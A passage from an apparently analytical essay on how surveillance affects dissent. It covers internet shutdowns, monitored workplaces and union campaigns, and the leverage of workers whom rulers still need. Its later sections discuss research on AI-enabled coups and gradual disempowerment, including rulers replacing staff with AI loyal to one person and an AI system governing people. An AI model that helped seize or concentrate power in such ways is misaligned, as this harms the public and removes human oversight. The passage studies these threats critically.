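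The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) mentions complaints from schoolchildren, lifestyle bloggers, pro-war reporters and regional governors. Hearing from such unusual critics probably made the government more cautious. But these people were defending an app they used every day, and some of them supported the war, so the episode doesn't show that opponents of the war could have organised as openly.

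### Iran's shutdowns

Anti-government protests in Iran intensified on January 8 and 9, 2026, and the authorities shut down the internet nationwide on January 8. The shutdown lasted several weeks, according to Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). The satellite service Starlink was one of the few ways left to get online, although users reported heavy interference. InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026) reports that an Iranian official said in October that the country had carried out its first successful operation to disable Starlink terminals during the protests. The official had reason to exaggerate, but the January reports of interference make at least partial success believable.

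A second shutdown ran from February 28 to May 26, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026). Even after it ended, users found it extremely difficult to reach Instagram and TikTok through VPNs, Habibinia reported in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026).

Unlike surveillance, a shutdown doesn't require the government to read anyone's messages, but the government also loses whatever people would have written. Families can still talk at home, though they cannot easily learn whether people in the next city are still protesting. In September a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity.

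### Does dissent always move elsewhere?

Anastasopoulos and Lian encourage opponents to challenge the "panopticon bluff", the false impression that the ruler can see everything. They note that people already adapt by covering their faces, writing in code and taking conversations out of public view. In each of these countries, people found another channel when one closed or became unsafe.

| Place | What closed or became unsafe | What people used instead | What has threatened the alternative |
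|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Posts on Chinese platforms | VPNs, Twitter, Telegram, AirDrop, dating apps | Phone searches, location records, limits on AirDrop |
| Zimbabwe | WhatsApp groups | Small circles of trusted friends | Informers among friends, colleagues and household staff |
| Russia, 2026 | WhatsApp and Telegram | VPNs and second phones | A traffic charge and a device register, both postponed |
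| Iran, 2026 | The whole internet | Starlink | Interference with terminals |

But these cases show that the monitoring was incomplete at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, days after the White Paper protests, so Chinese censors worked that weekend without the language models that can now interpret posts cheaply. Private chats protect dissenters only as long as the state cannot read them or get an informer into them.

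Teacher Li's account lost followers under police pressure, but many people kept sending him reports despite the risk. In February 2024 he warned that police in China had summoned some of his followers for questioning, and large numbers of people unfollowed him within hours, according to China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium*. ChinaAid's *Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher* (2025) reports that he was still receiving about a hundred submissions a day in 2025.

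The evidence that dissent has always moved elsewhere is lopsided, although the claim is fair as history. Journalists can interview a woman with two phones, but someone who gave up and installed Max is less newsworthy and may not want to talk. The alternatives also tend to require more money, skill or courage than what they replaced. A committed activist will accept that, but a mildly discontented neighbour may not, and any large protest needs such people.

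## Field studies of monitored workplaces

Most mildly discontented people have jobs, and many are now watched more closely at work than most governments try to watch their citizens. Workplaces are also easier to study than dictatorships, because researchers can interview employees and managers, and legal cases sometimes reveal what a company did.

### From a scanner to a warning

GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a 2025 report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists what employers record. In offices they collect screenshots, keystrokes, mouse movements, calls and camera images. In vehicles they track location, speed and braking, and in warehouses they use scanners, cameras and wearable sensors.

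In algorithmic management, software uses monitoring records to assign, measure and evaluate work and to discipline workers. In a warehouse, for example, a scanner logs the time of each item. The software compares the worker's pace with a target, which the employer usually bases on the output of a group of workers, and flags anyone who falls short. A manager may then issue a warning, or the software may start the dismissal process.

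Monitoring records can be misleading. In one of GAO's examples, a housekeeper cannot finish a hotel room because there are no towels. With no supervisor on site to tell, she may get a reprimand. Some tools also don't count time spent helping other people.

Measuring workers' pace can discourage conversation even without microphones. Suppose a packer has to scan 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. If she stops for ten minutes to talk to a colleague, she has to scan one item every ten seconds for the rest of the hour to catch up. If the colleague stops too, both scanners appear idle in the records, in the same aisle at the same time.

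### How many workplaces do this

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 middle managers about 15 kinds of tool, from software used to set shifts to software used to punish poor performance. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one. The average was 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include recording working hours. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reports a much lower figure for decisions that affect employees' working lives.

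The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports a survey in which 37% of EU workers said their employer automatically monitored their hours, and 14% said cameras monitored their activities. Software set the schedules of 24% and allocated tasks to 21%. In a 2024 survey of US workers described by Equitable Growth (2026), 69% reported some electronic monitoring, including cameras (45%) and productivity monitoring (37%).

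Monitoring of communications matters most for offstage spaces, and estimates of it vary widely. The managers' answers in the table come from TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement by the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD. The workers' answers come from Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US*, which reports a Pew Research Center survey, from Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, and from WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

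| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US managers | Their firm uses tools to monitor conversations and other communications | 55% |
| Managers in four European countries | The same | 6% |
| Japanese managers | The same | 8% |
| US workers | Their employer tracks messages on work accounts | 44% |
| EU workers | Their employer monitors their calls or emails | 12% |
| Freelancers on online platforms in Europe | The platform monitors their communications | Two-thirds |

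The gap between the United States and Europe appears in both managers' and workers' answers, so it is probably real. Its size is less certain, because workers may not know what their employer reads.

### Truck drivers and electronic logs

US law limits how long truck drivers may work. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, and many falsified them. Since 2017 the government has required electronic logging devices, which record the hours automatically. According to The American Prospect's *Cyborgs on the Highways* (2022), the sociologist Karen Levy had already spent years interviewing drivers at truck stops, so she could treat the new rule as a natural experiment. For her book *Data Driven*, she also visited trade shows, law offices and truck-stop bars.

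Falsifying a log looks like the false compliance Scott described, but employers often benefited from it too. Phenomenal World (2022) points out that paper logs let both drivers and companies evade the limits on hours. A tired driver who logged eight hours instead of twelve may have been deceiving the government on the boss's orders.

According to Levy's *Labor Under Many Eyes*, the devices did little to reduce fatigue or make the roads safer, but they gave employers and other companies a foundation for their own monitoring. Her earlier article, *The Contexts of Control* (2015), describes how fleet management systems send detailed data about drivers' location and behaviour to a distant dispatcher. A dispatcher who once had to take a driver's word about a delay can now check it against the record.

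The drivers therefore lost unobserved time, but they may still have been able to talk unobserved. A log records that a truck was parked overnight but not what its driver said in the bar, where Levy could still hear complaints. The study provides little evidence about whether monitoring prevents strikes, because deregulation and employers' campaigns against unions had been breaking up this workforce since the 1970s.

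### Airport screeners who hid from cameras

Airport screeners had fewer ways to get out of sight than truck drivers, but they still tried. In *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance*, Anteby and Chan (2018) studied US Transportation Security Administration employees who worked under closed-circuit cameras at a large urban airport. The study drew on interviews with 89 employees and their managers, according to Boston University, where Anteby worked.

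Screeners felt that managers noticed only their mistakes. One thought managers were "looking for excuses to slap you on the hand". Screeners responded with what Anteby and Chan call "invisibility practices", such as hiding from the cameras, going for walks and lingering in restrooms. They also avoided talking to supervisors, according to Boston College, Chan's university. This made managers suspicious, so they increased the monitoring, which gave screeners more reason to hide.

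Using an offstage space can attract attention if few people have an innocent reason to go there. A worker is less conspicuous going to a restroom than to a blind spot behind a baggage machine, though a manager can still count the restroom visits. Trying to avoid government monitoring can also arouse suspicion, as with "off-grid" phones in Xinjiang.

The study covers one airport and had no comparison group without cameras, so managers might have added some of the monitoring anyway. Its strength is that Anteby and Chan heard from both the screeners who hid and the people who responded to the hiding. The screeners mostly acted individually, and spending twenty minutes alone in a restroom gives someone a break from the cameras but does not help them find out who else is angry.

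### The union vote at Bessemer

Workers at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, voted against joining a union in early 2021, by 1,798 votes to 738. *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), by Northwestern University sociologist Teke Wiggin, examines Amazon's campaign against the union. It draws on dozens of interviews with workers and on records Wiggin requested from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections.

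Boguslaw (2025) found that the devices that directed workers' tasks also displayed anti-union messages, along with questions that workers thought were meant to measure support for the union. At meetings where managers argued against the union, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. Workers also received messages through the phone app they needed for their shifts and pay, so they could not simply ignore it.

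At the same time, Amazon made the work less harsh by relaxing quotas, stopping automatic dismissals for missing them, and sending human resources managers onto the floor to deal with complaints. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting". The company could tighten the rules again after the vote.

If workers lose interest in a union while their employer is both monitoring them and easing their grievances, either could be the reason. Boguslaw writes that the vote proves the surveillance and discipline system "highly effective", but one lost election cannot prove that. New Labor Forum's *It'll Take a Movement* (2021) gives another explanation: the warehouse had opened during the pandemic, and few workers knew each other. Because of the virus, the union had to replace mass meetings with phone calls and Zoom.

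Amazon workers on Staten Island, New York, voted for a union a year later, by 2,654 to 2,131. They had the same employer and similar technology, so the technology alone does not determine the outcome. But Amazon has refused to bargain with them, and they do not yet have a contract.

### Break rooms and car parks

In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They use "spacing" for an employer's efforts to stop workers communicating. During the pandemic, Amazon used cameras and AI to keep warehouse workers apart, which had an obvious medical purpose. But one worker said the company also moved suspected organisers around so that "you cannot talk to your colleagues".

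Reiber and colleagues' article is a good collection of what workers and labour officials alleged or established, but they chose not to consider employers' statements. Reiber also took part in the Boston University campaign.

Workers who cannot talk at their stations have to talk at the edges of the workplace. At Bessemer, union members handed out flyers at the gate, where drivers had to stop at a traffic light. Amazon lobbied officials to change the light's timing, according to Reiber and colleagues. The company also had a mailbox for ballots installed in the car park, within view of its security cameras. The mailbox gave workers the impression that Amazon controlled the vote, and largely for that reason an NLRB official later ordered a second election, without requiring proof that the company had watched anyone post a ballot.

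Organisers at Amazon on Staten Island talked to workers in break rooms and at the bus stop outside. This became easier in December 2021, when Amazon agreed in a national settlement with the NLRB to stop making off-duty workers leave its premises within 15 minutes of a shift if they were organising. A break room with a camera can evidently still be useful to organisers when workers have a recognised right to be there.

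Workers managed by software can also plan resistance in a car park. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers waiting together at Reagan National Airport all switched off their apps shortly before planes landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers switched back on. The companies could record every driver's location but could not hear the drivers agree on when to switch off.

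### Drivers' and couriers' chat groups

Delivery couriers rarely have a break room. They work alone, take instructions from a phone and may never meet a manager. In *Riders on the Storm* (2020), Arianna Tassinari and Vincenzo Maccarrone found that couriers in Britain and Italy built solidarity in chat groups and in the places where they waited for orders, and that this helped them strike. The chats kept couriers in touch across different shifts and districts, but many of the relationships had started on the street.

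Workers' posts in a private online group stay private only if every member can be trusted. Wiggin's study describes an Amazon programme that monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, as well as websites and discussion forums. The programme aimed to "capture" and categorise posts, including complaints from warehouse workers and plans for strikes or protests. The news site Motherboard revealed the programme in September 2020 and reported that many of the groups belonged to Flex drivers, who deliver Amazon parcels in their own cars. Amazon said the team had been trying to support drivers, but that its approach did not meet the company's standards and had ended.

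The drivers had kept talking because they did not know that Amazon was reading their posts. Monitoring therefore exposed their offstage space without stopping the conversation there, at least until the report appeared. Boguslaw says Wiggin also recorded accounts of workers who lost their jobs over social media posts about conditions.

Starbucks workers were more exposed online but had more success. Their shops are small and scattered, so they did much of their organising through social media. The company's media relations department tracked likes, shares and comments on posts about the union, and managers looked at workers' Instagram stories. Reiber and colleagues report that the union still spread to about 550 shops, though it had no contract when they wrote. Starbucks did not constantly monitor the work itself electronically, and this helped organisers, according to one report they cite.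 Baristas could start a conversation behind the counter and continue it online.

Graduate workers at Boston University avoided their employer's systems by setting up their own Slack, a workplace chat service. This gave them privacy, but some departments remained hard to reach. When they went on strike, the university first planned to have academic staff report which students were striking. After protests, it instead required everyone not on strike to fill in a weekly online form to get paid. The form removed the protection a sympathetic professor might have given by not reporting a striker.

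### Software that reads messages or predicts trouble

Employers can also use AI to analyse messages on their own systems. CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, whose software does this for services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware said its archive covered about 20 billion interactions by more than three million employees. According to the company, its analytics tool showed how groups of employees felt without naming individuals, but a separate tool for investigations could identify people.

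A manager who learns that staff in one shop are unhappy about pay can hold anti-union meetings there, offer a small rise or transfer some employees without knowing who complained. This makes the calibration dilemma less serious, because if the manager is wrong about a shop, the only result may be an unnecessary meeting.

In 2020 *Business Insider* published details of a "heat map" that Amazon used to rank its Whole Foods supermarkets by their risk of unionisation. The map used data such as staff turnover, calls to human resources and violations of safety rules. Because it did not rely on private messages, workers could not lower a shop's score by keeping quiet in a chat group. There is no public test of how well the map predicted union drives, so Reiber and colleagues go too far when they suggest that such tools make it "no surprise" that Amazon rarely faces a union election.

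*Who's Got the Power?* (2026), a paper by the US privacy group EPIC, calls the use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or remove organisers "algorithmic unionbusting". The paper acknowledges that the practice can be hard to recognise. A worker whose hours fall after a union meeting may not be able to tell whether the cause was a manager, the scheduling software or a slow month.

### Effects on performance, stress and rule-breaking

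Field studies show how monitoring works in particular workplaces, but they cannot give its average effect. To estimate that, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 70 samples from 63 studies. It reports correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
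|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour includes wasting the employer's resources, mistreating colleagues and working less than agreed, so it overlaps with everyday resistance. The increase associated with monitoring is small. In a group of 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored workers, a correlation of 0.09 would put about 55 of the monitored workers and about 45 of the unmonitored ones in the half that breaks the rules more.

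Monitoring may provoke some rule-breaking, as workers who feel distrusted take revenge, but employers may also monitor more closely where people already break the rules. The data come from workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues, and some monitored workers may not admit to loafing. The result still casts doubt on employers' expectation that monitoring will stop foot-dragging, and the lack of a performance gain is consistent with Bernstein's experiment with curtains in a phone factory.

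These averages combine studies with different results. Monitoring was unrelated to stress in laboratory studies, but the correlation was 0.16 in field studies. Its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25 when workers also had performance targets, as they do in many warehouses. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, long before employers could use language models. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) conclude that researchers should treat digital monitoring as a source of strain separate from algorithmic management.

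None of the four outcomes in the meta-analysis measures whether people talk to each other. Workers could stop discussing pay while performing as well as before and feeling slightly more stressed, and the meta-analysis would not detect that they had stopped.

### What US law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to organise and to discuss pay and conditions, with or without a union. Employers may not spy on this activity or give workers the impression that they are doing so. According to a 1993 court decision quoted by Legal Dive, employees should be able to take part in union campaigns without fear that managers are "peering over their shoulders". The law therefore covers some harm that arises merely because workers believe they are being watched.

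The US National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover many of the people in these studies, because airport screeners are federal employees and platforms usually classify drivers and couriers as independent contractors. Employers can also stop staff from using company email and chat for union organising, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Turning the Page*. That pushes workers towards private apps, where they have more privacy but may find it harder to reach everyone.

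In October 2022 the NLRB's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, warned in a memorandum that digital surveillance could prevent employees from organising confidentially. She planned to ask the board to restrict intrusive monitoring and automated management. Her acting successor withdrew the memorandum in February 2025, according to GAO. The withdrawal ended the effort to extend the ban on spying but left the ban itself in place.

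Enforcement has since moved further in employers' favour. In March 2026 the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, told regional offices to scale back cases that challenge workplace rules only for a possible chilling effect (Teachout, 2026, *NLRB Memo Signals Shift in Workplace Rule Enforcement*). In August a new member gave Republicans a 3–1 majority on the board, which the law firm Jackson Lewis expects to last until at least December 2027. Later that month Carey named more than a dozen earlier decisions she wants the board to overturn, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026).

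A worker who can prove that a manager secretly joined a union chat probably still has a strong case. It will be harder to challenge a monitoring system solely on the grounds that it makes people afraid to talk. EPIC wants the board to presume that the more intrusive forms of electronic surveillance are illegal and to make employers disclose all workplace surveillance.

Even a successful case may come too late. The NLRB can order an employer to stop the violation, reinstate workers and pay lost wages, but it cannot impose fines. Bessemer workers voted again in 2022, and a third election was still unscheduled when Reiber and colleagues published their article in 2026. Many of the people who started the campaign will have left before it is held.

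### European limits on monitoring

European workers can rely on privacy law as well as labour law. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his personal messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. An employer may therefore read some messages, but it needs a good reason and must usually tell staff first. Advance warning protects workers from secret observation, though it may also make them talk less.

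Data protection law also limits the measurement of work. In December 2023 the French regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, and Amazon challenged the fine. The company's scanners recorded when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and when a scanner was idle for ten minutes or more. The regulator objected that workers might have to justify every short interruption.

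The EU's AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. Its rules for AI that monitors and evaluates employees were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

The EU's Platform Work Directive offers the strongest protection for offstage spaces. It prohibits platforms from processing data about workers' private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives, and from using personal data to predict whether people will organise. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other and must not monitor it. EU governments had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there has been almost no time to see whether they enforce it. The directive covers couriers and drivers on platforms but not workers such as ordinary warehouse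 employees.

### How far employers resemble states

An employer has much less power over a person than a state does. Workers go home after a shift, and a union can phone them there. They can quit, and their employer can't imprison them. Dismissal is still a serious threat, especially in the United States, where a dismissed worker's family may also lose its health insurance. Starbucks workers gave this as a reason for not discussing the union.

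The freedom to quit protects individual workers but can weaken them as a group. The angriest workers may leave first, and their replacements have to learn whom to trust. Dissidents in a closed country cannot leave, so they may have longer to build up both anger and the relationships they need to act on it.

Some of the findings probably apply to states anyway. Amazon could read nominally private groups, much as informers in Zimbabwe did. The airport study also plausibly explains how evasion leads to more surveillance, and a state can increase surveillance much further than an airport manager can. The small rise in rule-breaking is a poorer guide to how people behave under a state, since they will risk a warning at work when they would not risk prison.

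The success of the Starbucks campaign is the finding that applies least to dictatorships. Its organisers could post openly because they had some legal protection, an independent press and customers who might boycott the company. These conditions also explain why so much is known about employers' tactics, since many of the best details come from leaks and legal cases that a dictatorship would try to suppress.

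The distinction between employer and state can also disappear. Chen Guojiang, a food courier in Beijing, ran WeChat groups in which more than 14,000 couriers shared advice and complaints about the delivery platforms. In February 2021 the police detained him on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" and held him for most of the year.

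## Arguments about rulers who still need human labour

The Beijing police could lock up Chen, but the delivery platforms still needed couriers. One hopeful argument about surveillance relies on this kind of dependence. It holds that people who do necessary work have leverage against mistreatment, however much a ruler can see.

### The argument and the objection

The ruler may be a person equipped with AI, or an AI system that has itself come to govern people. The argument has four steps:

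1. The ruler still needs human work, for example to run power stations, process taxes or make arrests.
2. The people who do this work can slow down, misreport what they are doing or refuse, which gives the ruler a reason to treat them tolerably.
3. These acts are much more powerful when people do them together, and acting together requires trust.
4. People build that trust by talking where the ruler cannot hear them.

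The objection is that monitoring could end this private talk long before the ruler stops needing the workers. The ruler would still depend on them as a group, but each worker would have to deal with the ruler alone.

There is good historical evidence that rulers need workers and that workers can withhold effort. The link from private talk to joint action is less certain, because Scott did not test his account of strikes and the students in Xu's study only said what they would do. The objection is also partly conjecture. Language models can already read messages in bulk, but there is no well-documented case of a ruler who silenced a whole workforce this way and continued to depend on it. Xinjiang comes closest, but mass detention there makes it hard to isolate the effect of monitoring. Any date by which AI could replace the workers is a forecast.

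### Strikes and slow work

In May 1974, a two-week strike by Protestant loyalists brought down the government of Northern Ireland. They opposed a plan to give the Republic of Ireland a say in running the region. Melaugh, in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, names support in power generation, gas and petrol distribution as a key factor in their success, though he thinks widespread Protestant alienation mattered more.

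Power cuts began at 7am on the first morning of the strike and had closed several large factories by lunchtime, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers’ Council strike*. The government eventually sent in the army to distribute fuel. Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), an account by a British socialist group, says the soldiers ran into technical problems at the refineries and at first moved less oil than the strikers had been allowing through.

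The strike took months to arrange. According to a book chapter in the online archive CAIN, the leaders postponed it from February 28 to March 8 and then to March 14. Billy Kelly, a power worker, grew so impatient that he considered going ahead with electricity "as the sole weapon". He persuaded politicians that he could do it, but he was unwilling to act without full backing.

This supports the claim that strikes need coordination, but is weaker evidence that they need secrecy. The leaders argued in a Belfast hotel and met Merlyn Rees, the British politician they would confront three months later. Armed loyalist groups also backed the strike, so it is hard to say what the workers achieved just by withdrawing their labour. If the government had read the leaders' messages, it might at least have taken them more seriously.

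Workers can slow down without the trust they would need to organise a walkout. Suppose 1,000 technicians keep a country's electricity running, and each quietly works 10% more slowly. The ruler loses the work of 100 people, but could make up for it by hiring another 111 equally slow technicians. If the 100 technicians who staff the control rooms walk out together instead, the ruler loses the same number of hours, but the lights go out and nobody can replace the whole control-room staff overnight.

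Workers who slow down also make no explicit demand, so a ruler who notices cannot tell whether better pay, a different manager or free elections would end the slowdown. Slow work can reduce what a ruler gains from governing badly, but it is a poor way to bargain.

People who can no longer strike may not slow down their work instead. Polish towns with more secret police had less foot-dragging, but the meta-analysis of monitored workplaces found slightly more rule-breaking. Withholding know-how is probably the safest form of individual resistance, because a camera can't record an experienced worker's failure to mention that a pump sticks in cold weather.

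### Officials who drag their feet

Rulers also need officials to carry out their orders. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) points out that a new president's executive orders often have no real effect until they change what public servants do.

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, applies the objection to civil servants. They can resist abuses of power by working slowly, leaking information or refusing to cooperate, and she argues that this is possible because politicians cannot perfectly observe what officials want or do. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI tools can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can therefore identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes, and calls for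 stronger legal protection for officials' autonomy.

Officials' wishes and actions leave different records. Suppose a tax inspector's messages show that she dislikes the government, and her files take twelve days each while her colleagues' take nine. She may be obstructing the government, or she may have harder files. Neither record proves obstruction, but a leader who values loyalty above fairness can dismiss her without proof.

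Some refusals do not depend on concealment. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" in October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. Surveillance would have made no difference, because they refused openly. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry that damaged Nixon.

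Open refusal of this kind needs a press and a legislature that can respond to it. Where a ruler controls both, quiet obstruction may be the only kind of refusal left, and Nagawa expects AI to expose it. Her argument therefore seems strongest for countries that already have few other checks on power.

A leader could also replace officials with AI instead of monitoring them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, could push states towards despotism by strengthening surveillance and automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. They also see an opposite danger, that states could lose legitimacy compared with private actors with powerful AI. Workers might then depend more on a company's restraint than on their government's.

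### Technicians at an occupied nuclear plant

Technicians appear to have more leverage than clerks because fewer people can do their jobs. For example, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. They had soldiers and checkpoints, but they still needed Ukrainian staff to keep the plant's six reactors safe.

About ten specialists from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, arrived two weeks later, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The nuclear option* (2026). Most came from a Russian nuclear plant. One witness said they did no maintenance as such, and another said they were "monitoring the processes and actions of the Ukrainian personnel". The occupiers evidently needed their own nuclear specialists to tell them what the Ukrainian engineers were doing.

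Rosatom then pressed the staff to sign new contracts. Ukrainska Pravda's *We are like 21st-century slaves here* (2023) reports that about 2,500 had signed by March 2023, while some others kept coming to work for radiation safety but would not sign anything. Ukraine's nuclear company put the number who refused contracts at 2,500, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Human rights activists count 7 torture chambers*. From February 2024, Russia barred people without a contract from the plant. Stimson Center's *The Enduring Risk of Human Error at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* cites International Atomic Energy Agency figures showing that about 11,500 people worked there before the war and 4,500 for Rosatom afterwards.

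The staff's skills did not protect them. *Seizing Power*, a report by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, documents the unlawful detention of at least 226 plant employees and other residents. The report, based mainly on 39 interviews, says the occupiers deliberately targeted licensed staff and specialists whose skills were critical to reactor safety. The hopeful argument tends to overlook that a ruler who needs people has a reason to force them to work as well as a reason to treat them well.

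The coercion did lead to staffing problems. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) described the remaining workforce as inadequate and insufficiently trained, and warned that losing even a few experienced reactor operators matters. The US government was supporting Ukraine, but the international agency shared its concern about staffing. The reactors have been shut down since September 2022. Truth Hounds does not attribute this to staff refusing to work, and there are other reasons to keep a plant near a front line shut. An idle plant also needs fewer operators, so the occupiers could probably do without more of them.

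One engineer who refused to sign, Ruslan Lavryk, also sabotaged equipment that Rosatom had brought in for television broadcasts. He left the plant after security agents threatened him. When they arrested him in 2024, they found on his phone a screenshot showing the position of Russian paratroopers and records of donations to Ukraine's army. A court sentenced him to 16 years for treason, based on the phone and a confession he said agents had tortured out of him. The charges covered the screenshot and the donations, not the sabotage. His phone had recorded what he sent to other people but apparently held no evidence of the sabotage.

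### What an expert can still conceal

Software is similarly better at monitoring technicians' messages to each other than at judging their work. The table gives four examples from an imagined power plant, and its last column is conjecture.

| What the technician does | What monitoring records | What takes expertise to judge | What a more capable AI might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | Absence and location | Very little | Find a replacement faster |
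| Says a repair needs three days | The report and the hours worked | Whether one day would have been enough | Compare it with earlier repairs and sensor readings |
| Stops a turbine because it is vibrating | The command and the vibration level | Whether the caution was reasonable | Simulate what would have happened otherwise |
| Does not mention a known weakness | Nothing | That there was anything to mention | Find the weakness itself |

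AI could also question every technician separately and compare their answers. Technicians who tell the truth about a pump will usually give similar answers, but those who lie will agree only if they have arranged their story. Some resistance that a technician could otherwise carry out alone would therefore require coordination, which monitoring makes harder.

The AI would still lack any knowledge that nobody had written down or measured. Technicians who knew it was learning from them might also teach it badly. But an AI that could reliably tell whether a three-day repair was necessary would have much of the knowledge the job requires. The ruler could use it to guide less skilled workers, who are easier to replace. The skilled technicians would then stop being indispensable at about the same time as they lost the ability to conceal unnecessary repairs.

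Strikes are more vulnerable to monitoring than individual deception is, because a program can detect that turbine operators are planning a walkout without any technical knowledge of turbines. A ruler could use such a program while still depending heavily on human experts. For some years, technicians might be able to deceive their supervisors individually but not to organize a strike.

Mistakes would hurt the ruler in those years. A government can wrongly ban thousands of people from travelling with little harm to itself, but if the police wrongly arrest three of a plant's 30 licensed operators, the plant loses a tenth of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between tightening their systems and abruptly loosening them, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". A ruler who needed the people under suspicion would have more reason to loosen the system, or to watch them without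 arresting anyone.

### If rulers stop needing people

This leverage is temporary if AI eventually does the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. As AI takes over these roles, states lose that reason to care about people's interests, even if elections continue. Strikes and unions also lose leverage, because employers can use AI instead.

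Kulveit and colleagues' best real-world evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Their governments tend to be less answerable to citizens. The comparison supports the argument about taxes better than the argument about labour, since an oil state may depend heavily on a small workforce. In Iran, for example, strikes by oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the Shah.

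In this account, people would lose influence even if they could still talk freely, because they would have nothing left to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. If that happened while the state still needed human labour, people would have trouble using their leverage, including to resist being replaced.

Davidson and colleagues describe a faster route, in which a head of state, military leader or AI company executive could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. AI workers could then make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who helped in the coup.

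Past coups also show why a ruler may not need to automate everything first. About 150 soldiers overthrew a president in Gabon, 60 did so in Dahomey (now Benin), and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Groups this small depend on other forces not intervening, and in Gabon French troops restored the president within days. Governing a country afterwards takes far more people than seizing its capital, so these figures are little evidence of how long a ruler could ignore a general strike.

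Davidson and colleagues wrote in their April 2025 report that these dangers required AI far more capable than any that then existed. AI has advanced a great deal since, but their most extreme scenarios also require robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers, and progress in software is weak evidence of progress in robotics.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive. In his view, these accounts describe feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. He cites the English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, the later Swing Riots against threshing machines, and American screenwriters' demands for limits on AI in 2023. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better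 placed to organise.

Jedlička is right that people would probably try to resist. But he concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and none of his examples involves rulers who could read their workers' private conversations in bulk. He mentions AI-enabled surveillance as a grievance that might bring more people into a movement, but doesn't consider whether it would stop them from organising one. He also says that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-enhanced security force would hold off a revolution, when they say only that a state might be able to do this.

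His strongest argument is that some of the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of very powerful AI, as well as from the AI itself, so it could begin before the AI arrives. If workers acted that early, they might still have both private places to talk and jobs that their rulers needed them to do. No one knows whether enough of them would act on a forecast.

### The people who run and enforce surveillance

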